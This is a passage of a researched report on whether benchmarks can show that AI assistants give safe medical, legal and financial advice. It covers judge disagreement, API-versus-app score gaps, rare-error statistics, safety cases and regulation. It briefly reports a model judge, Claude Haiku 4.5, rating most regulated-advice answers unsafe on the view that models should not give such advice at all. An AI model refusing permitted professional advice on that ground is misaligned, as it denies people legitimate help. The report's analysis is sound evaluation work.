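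The evidence for law and finance is more limited. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that wording exam questions less directly lowered models' accuracy by 7 points on average and by 19.8 points in law, but it tested older models on only 100 questions across six subjects. Writing new questions seems to help. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), leading models were much worse at guessing missing parts of newly generated finance questions than of existing benchmark questions.

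### How far model judges agree

Many of the tests described above use a model to grade open-ended answers. Two model judges can rank answers similarly by harm but give them different scores. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five small models rate 2,849 medical answers for harm, from 0 to 1. The strictest judge gave an average of 0.158 and the most lenient 0.072, even though no other pair of judges had more closely correlated scores. A company could therefore halve its reported harm by changing the judge. The most lenient judge had also written all the answers, which may help to explain its low scores.

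*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same pattern in essay grading. Judges that ranked essays about equally well differed in strictness by more than a full grade step on each of five criteria. This difference matters little when a developer uses one judge to compare two assistants, but it matters a great deal when the developer reports that "2% of answers are harmful", because a different judge might have given a figure of 1% or 4%.

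Agreement about what is safe is especially poor for professional advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among six models asked whether answers were safe. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.60 for violence, crime and similar subjects, but −0.04 for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

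The judges still agreed on that second group 74% of the time, but two judges who each called a random 85% of answers safe would agree just as often (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.74). One of the six judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what "safe" means, and a more precise rubric might reduce it.

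A clearer rubric may not help judges notice what is missing from a response. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read one judge's verdicts closely and found that the judge was better at recognizing appropriate content than at noticing missing warnings. This weakness is serious in medicine because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

Judges agree more on some tasks than on others. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges scoring answer quality had an agreement score (alpha) of 0.87. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite an alpha of 0.042 from Nasser's *Evaluative Fingerprints* (2026), but judges in that study applied rubrics to video-based items, so it is weak evidence about medical harm.

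Studies of severity also found limited agreement. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two judges rated errors on a nine-level severity scale, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.29. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's harm ratings of mental-health conversations with experts' verdicts and found kappas of 0.33 to 0.39. NOHARM avoids much of this problem because its severity ratings come from physicians.

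### From the tested model to the product

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets programs send it prompts. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company adds instructions, tools and safety filters. The company may also choose a lower reasoning effort than the maximum used for many published scores, because long reasoning is slow and expensive.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to each chatbot and to the closest matching API model, within seconds of each other. They used paid accounts, opened a new chat for every question, and turned off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools.

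On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. If a model scored 95% through the API, a 3.4-point gap would mean about two-thirds more errors in the app.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behavior by changing the API's settings and adding instructions that people had published as the companies' own, but this didn't reliably close the gap. They also couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model. The cause therefore remains uncertain, but users of the app get the lower accuracy either way.

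The product can also do better than the API. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, the chat version was less accurate than the API without web search but more accurate with it, at 84.4% compared with 80.6%. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API, while ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. A hospital therefore can't subtract a standard 3 points from a published score and has to test the product its staff or patients will use.

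People on a free plan may also get a smaller model than the one that earned the published score. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared smaller and larger models from six developers on three of their exam sets. The larger models scored 10.1 points higher when questions came with answer options and 13.4 points higher when they didn't, so the multiple-choice format understated the gap.

Safety filters can matter even more. Claude Fable 5's refusals showed that two products with the same model name can give very different results when only one has a fallback model.

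A test of the right product can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the time of every request because providers update their models without announcing it. If a clinic tests an assistant in March and the company changes its filters in April, the clinic's results are for a version that is no longer in use.

### Who catches the errors

The harm an assistant does also depends on what people do with its answers. In the Oxford study, many participants never acted on a relevant condition the model had mentioned. People may also follow bad advice, and how often they do depends largely on whether they can tell that it is bad.

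If a share e of answers contains a serious error, and checking catches a share c of those errors, the share of answers with an uncaught error is

e × (1 − c)

The table applies this to invented figures.

| Situation | Answers with an error | Errors caught | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist checks every dose | 5% | nine in ten | 0.5% |
| A patient relies on common sense | 5% | one in five | 4% |
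| The patient uses a much better model | 1% | one in five | 0.8% |
| The pharmacist uses a better model and checks less carefully | 2.5% | three in four | 0.6% |

The first two rows describe the same model with the same score, but the patient is exposed to eight times as many errors as the pharmacist lets through. Even when the patient uses a model that makes a fifth as many errors, more go uncaught than when the pharmacist uses the original model. In the last row, a better model leads to slightly more uncaught errors because the pharmacist has come to trust it. A benchmark score can't show what share of errors people will catch, because that depends on who they are, how much time they have, and what they can check the answer against.

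The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. A pharmacist who catches nine in ten errors might catch every misplaced decimal point but miss a dangerous interaction with a drug the patient never mentioned. The errors that remain could then be worse than average.

A second check helps less if both checkers tend to miss the same errors. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, but if the second only rereads the first one's notes, the total may stay close to 90%.

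### Rare but severe errors

Most errors do no lasting damage, so a safety claim depends mainly on the few that could cause someone to die or lose their home. An average score contains little information about these few errors, especially if it includes partial credit.

A test can easily contain no severe errors because it is too small. Suppose an assistant makes a severe error in a share p of cases. The probability that n independent cases include none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

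(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 cases without a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error. If there were one severe error, it would need about 47,000 cases.

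This standard is much stricter than 99% reliability, which a model with a 16-hour time horizon may reach only on five-minute tasks. It may still be too lax for a product with tens of millions of users.

The cases also have to be independent. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks provide only as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases, so even a system that made no severe errors on any of the tasks could have a true severe-error rate of 1.6% to 2.6%.

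The grader has to be reliable too. If it detects only 80% of severe errors, the number of cases required rises from 30,000 to 37,500. If it also wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, experts will have to investigate more than 30 false alarms before they can report that no severe errors were found.

Testers can reduce these numbers by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose 2% of health questions involve an emergency, and severe errors happen only in emergencies. If an assistant handles 600 emergency cases without a severe error, its severe error rate in emergencies is probably below 0.5%, or below 1 in 10,000 across all questions. Testing randomly chosen questions would take about 30,000 cases to establish the same limit. But concentrating on emergencies works only if the testers already know where severe errors occur. An assistant might handle every heart attack correctly and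 still harm someone through its answer to a routine question about an herbal supplement.

### Why failures are stronger evidence than passes

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that no test proves safety, and that without benchmarks people would choose assistants by reputation or a few impressive demonstrations. Benchmarks can separate strong models from weak ones. The four best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were too close to rank, but all of them were clearly better than the weakest. Benchmarks also expose specific failures, such as the missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health. A company that repeats the same test before every update may find a new problem before its users do.

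This reply is right about comparing models and finding faults, but a high score still isn't evidence that serious harm is rare. A claim of safety is much easier to refute than to establish. If an assistant's true rate of severe errors were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one in 100 independent cases would be about 1%. One confirmed severe error in a small test is therefore good evidence against a claim that the rate is that low, while supporting the claim takes about 30,000 cases without a severe error.

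Some negative conclusions need very little data. A single invented case refutes a vendor's promise that its legal tool never hallucinates. If an assistant often misses emergencies even when it is given all the facts in a clear paragraph, a company has good reason not to offer it for unsupervised triage, because real users will usually give it less information. If an update performs clearly worse than the old version on the same valid questions, the company should find out why before releasing it.

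However, a low score doesn't always justify a negative conclusion. A model may fail because the reference answer is wrong, a filter blocked the question, the harness lacked a necessary program, or the testers kept only tasks that earlier models had failed. Low scores can also go out of date quickly, as they did on *BenchCAD*. A failure is the strongest evidence against deployment when an expert has confirmed it, it occurred in the current product, and the test was no harder than the situation users will face.

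## What evidence and rules govern deployment in each domain?

Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a company to show that its chat assistant gives safe medical, legal or financial advice before the public can use it. Their rules apply mostly to software sold for a medical purpose, to certain automated decisions about people, and to licensed professionals and regulated firms. Companies can get much better evidence than a benchmark score, but regulators rarely ask for it outside medicine.

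### Evidence beyond a benchmark

A company can start by running its assistant on live cases without letting anyone act on the answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this shadow deployment in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. A hospital could send each new emergency case to the assistant, hide the reply from staff, and later compare it with the final diagnosis. This can reveal problems with messy notes, unusual patients or the installed product that a benchmark would miss, but not how doctors would react to the advice, because they never see it.

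The main burden is experts' time, since reviewing 3,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. If none contains a severe error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the true rate. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden answer warns of an emergency that the staff have missed.

A randomized trial gives the assistant to some people and not to others, so it can detect whether people do better with it. The results include the effects of trusting a wrong answer or ignoring a right one. Such a trial measures the human and the AI together, and the law firm WSGR notes that the FDA may evaluate them that way.

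Trials must be very large, and therefore very expensive, to detect rare harms. A trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in recovery as small as the one in the Nairobi clinics. It would need about 235,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of severe harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and the company might replace the model before the trial ended.

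Limited release with monitoring can reach those numbers, because the company learns from ordinary use. FDA describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for changes in performance as patients or models change. But random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If 10,000 conversations include ten severe errors and clinicians read 2% of them at random, they have only an 18% chance of seeing any of the errors. They would do better to read mostly conversations about emergencies and doses.

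The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is released in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly that it should, because a study before launch tests one version that the company may soon replace. Innolitics helps companies get medical software approved, so its clients would benefit from cheaper approval, but its point about versions is sound. However, this approach exposes patients to the errors the company is trying to find, and monitoring protects them only if somebody can quickly withdraw the product.

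Incident reporting can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, such as an interaction with an herbal supplement. It costs little, but it works only after someone has been hurt, and only if they connect the injury with the assistant's answer. Like the counts of fake citations in court, incident reports can't be used to calculate an error rate. US law requires medical device makers to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Makers of general assistants that aren't medical devices have no equivalent duty to report individual injuries from bad advice.

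### Safety cases

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear, rail and aviation companies have long written them. The author starts with the overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. A good safety case also lists the assumptions and what would make the argument fail, so that reviewers know where to challenge it.

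UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, is a useful example for medicine because its task is so narrow. The patient's doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for changing the dose. A language model talks to the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as the law firm Steptoe explains. A safety case for such an app might look like this:

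| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The dose always follows the doctor's plan | Automatic tests of the dosing program, including its limits |
| The program receives the right readings | Conversations with varied patients, checked against their glucose meters |
| Patients understand the instructions | A usability study with patients like the intended users |
| Dangerous symptoms reach a clinician | Simulated cases of low blood sugar, then shadow deployment |
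| Updates don't break any of this | All the tests repeated before each update |

The second claim is probably the weakest. Suppose a patient says their morning reading is 80 and the app records 180. If the doctor's plan adds 2 units of insulin for any reading above 130, the patient takes 22 units instead of 20, when they may have needed fewer than 20. The plan limits the damage from one mistake, but if the app kept making this error, the dose could climb to the maximum. Copying readings directly from the meter would remove most of this risk.

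FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 without asking for an argument of this kind. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* found the app substantially equivalent to an older insulin product with the same intended use. FDA relied on usability studies and software documents, and entered "not applicable" under clinical studies. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The vendor blog IntuitionLabs traces the product to a Stanford-led randomized trial published in 2023, so some clinical evidence did exist. FDA also authorized a plan that allows six kinds of change to the app, provided that every software test passes and the fixed dosing logic stays in place.

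Suppose a company wants to buy a rival that has 500 supplier contracts. An assistant reviews the contracts for clauses that let a supplier cancel after a takeover, and a lawyer checks every clause it finds. The safety claim is that the review misses no more of these clauses than a junior lawyer would.

Invented clauses are fairly easy to prevent, because the assistant can quote each clause and a simple program can check that the quotation appears in the contract. Missed clauses are harder to catch, because nobody rereads a contract in which the assistant found nothing. Suppose lawyers read a random 100 of 400 such contracts and find no missed clauses. If ten of the 400 contained one, there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of the ten. The lawyers should therefore read the most valuable contracts themselves, and test junior lawyers on some of the same documents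 to see what they miss. The argument would no longer hold if the next purchase involved scanned contracts in another language.

Companies can write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case for an assistant therefore needs a reviewer with the expertise and authority to reject it.

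### Medical software in the United States and Europe

The FDA regulates medical devices, including software with a medical purpose, but not AI models as such. Software that supports health professionals is not legally a device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the professional can review the basis for its advice. According to the training organization CITI Program, similar software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device.

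FDA loosened its approach in January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA issued the changes without seeking public comment. It adds that neither of the two revised documents specifically mentions AI, although FDA's commissioner presented them as promoting AI innovation. The current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is dated 29 January.

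The August discussion paper is more specific about language models, but it isn't binding. It ranks a function's risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example that software prescribing on its own would carry less risk with antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than with clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Software that only gives advice can also rank high. Innolitics' examples are advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and how to adjust insulin.

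Several of FDA's ideas would address weaknesses in current benchmarks. Developers would test the finished product instead of the underlying model. A model could grade the answers only if it were independent of the device company and the underlying model's developer. Sending every patient to hospital would count as an error, as would missing an emergency. FDA also suggests that a firm instruction is still an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added. The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that FDA may treat functions for patients as riskier because patients may not recognize a wrong output.

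FDA closed the comment period on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But a developer can't see whether a particular hospital's staff have time to check the output. The US Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part ranking but asks FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

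The FDA hasn't said which generative AI functions meet that definition. The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent assessment body, and the requirements are strictest where a wrong decision could kill. The EU AI Act will add duties for such "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy.

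Those AI Act duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, lists credit scoring under the 2027 deadline and medical devices under the 2028 one.

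The stand-alone list also covers emergency triage, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges apply the law. It doesn't include answering a tenant's legal question, recommending a fund to a saver or calculating the size of a beam. Makers of general-purpose models have other duties under the Act, such as documenting their models, but don't have to prove that the models give good professional advice.

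### Lawyers, financial firms and engineers

In the other three domains, the rules mostly make a person or firm responsible for the work, whatever tool produced it. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association said that lawyers must understand the limits of the AI they use and check its output as closely as the tool and task require. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Judges can punish lawyers who cite invented cases, and the rule also covers people who represent themselves, though they are much less able to check whether a case is real.

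FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told firms in 2024 that its existing rules on supervision and communications apply to generative AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. In 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, so firms still work mainly under these general duties.

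The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a similar approach. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support good outcomes for retail customers. A bank whose chatbot wrongly told customers that they could each put £60,000 into a pension would be accountable for the error. The duty applies to firms that the FCA regulates, which ordinarily don't include the makers of general assistants.

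US states license professional engineers, who must seal the plans for many buildings and public works. An engineer may seal only work done under their own control and supervision, and AI can't hold a license. But many engineers who design manufactured products are exempt from licensing, and software rarely needs a licensed engineer's approval. Even where a seal is required, an engineer who only read the assistant's calculation wouldn't catch an error like the undersized library beam.

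### Direct answers to the public

These rules leave a gap when someone asks a general assistant for help. If a doctor tells a patient to change their insulin dose, medical licensing and negligence law apply. If UpDoc does it, device law applies too. If ChatGPT does it, there may be no doctor, and OpenAI may say it never intended the product to treat anyone. The patient can still sue, but general consumer and negligence law mostly applies after the harm has happened.

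Lawsuits have begun to challenge ChatGPT's medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died are suing, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that another suit, in July 2026, accused OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states' accusations include dangerous medical advice. These are allegations, and a few lawsuits can't show how often such harm occurs.

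The companies' own policies fill only part of the gap. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The date for Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies.

| Company and date | Professional advice | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Nobody may build or offer a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is suitably involved | A human must review high-stakes medical, legal and financial actions |
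| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | A qualified person must review individual medical, legal, tax and investment recommendations first, and the recipient must know that AI was involved | The same applies to decisions on credit, insurance, housing and jobs, with exceptions for some wholly favorable ones |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | Nobody may make misleading claims of expertise in order to deceive | A human must supervise automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights |

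OpenAI's earlier wording banned the "provision" of such advice without a professional. Many users thought ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson explained that people could still ask, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. The new wording is clearer because it applies to people who build tools for others, so it doesn't stop someone from asking ChatGPT about their own medication.

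Anthropic's rule is the most detailed, and it suits a clinic that uses Claude to advise patients. But it doesn't spell out how a person who asks Claude about their own dose would get a qualified reviewer. General information, such as how a drug works, is exempt, but a follow-up question can easily lead to personal advice. Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations also leaves out engineering design, so it wouldn't cover the undersized beam. Separate rules apply when Claude controls dangerous equipment, and those rules require that limits on force, temperature or dose not depend on the model.

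In 2025, Google told users in its generative AI terms not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which applies to developers who use Google's specialized health models, bars the unlicensed practice of any profession.

These warnings are hard to reconcile with products made for the same subjects. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health for health questions but says it supports medical care rather than replacing it. That distinction may keep a product outside device law, but it doesn't help a user judge whether to trust a reply about chest pain. When companies sell assistants to hospitals and banks, a professional or a regulated firm can at least take responsibility for the output. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers as a way to shift liability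 to users, who are usually the least able to spot an error.

### Compared with a professional, or with nothing?

To decide whether an assistant is safe enough, regulators must choose what to compare it with. Some people would hold it to the standard of a doctor, lawyer or adviser. Others would compare it with what the user would otherwise have, which may be a web search or no help at all.

Supporters of the professional standard can point out that people treat the advice as professional. In the blind comparison by Schneiders and colleagues, people were more willing to act on it than on a lawyer's advice. A company that advertises professional-quality work also has little reason to object if regulators test that claim.

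But the trade publication Digital Health Insights raises the question of what "good enough" means when human clinicians make mistakes too. FDA's options for judging open-ended answers include a panel of qualified clinicians and the typical performance of clinicians in practice, and these could give opposite results. A system that correctly diagnosed 60% of typical emergency cases would beat the general physicians in Microsoft's study, yet a panel of specialists might still judge it unsafe. The professional standard can also deny useful help to people who can't afford a professional.

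The best evidence comparing AI with no care comes from NOHARM, where recommending nothing had the potential for severe harm more often than even the worst AI system did. However, the NOHARM cases came from doctors consulting specialists, so those patients already had a doctor and wouldn't have gone without care. People have told Claude that they couldn't reach or pay for a professional, and the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with unaided clinical judgment, a delayed specialist review or no treatment.

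This comparison isn't always the easier one to pass. In the Oxford study, people with a 2024 model did no better than people using their normal sources. An assistant may also change what people do. Suppose serious harm follows 1% of problems when people see a doctor, 4% when they rely on the assistant and 8% when they get no help. If everyone would otherwise go without help, the assistant halves the harm. If 80% would otherwise have seen a doctor, the rate without the assistant would be 2.4%, so the assistant increases harm. It does so whenever more than about 57% would otherwise have seen a doctor.

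To estimate that percentage, which conversation logs don't show, researchers could offer an assistant to a random half of a group and count doctor visits, delays and injuries in both halves. The percentage would probably differ between countries where people can see a doctor the same day and countries where they wait months, and between tax questions and custody disputes.

The choice of comparison matters much less for many emergencies. Someone with signs of a stroke can usually call an ambulance whether or not they can afford a private doctor, so poor access to professionals does not justify an assistant telling them to wait until tomorrow.
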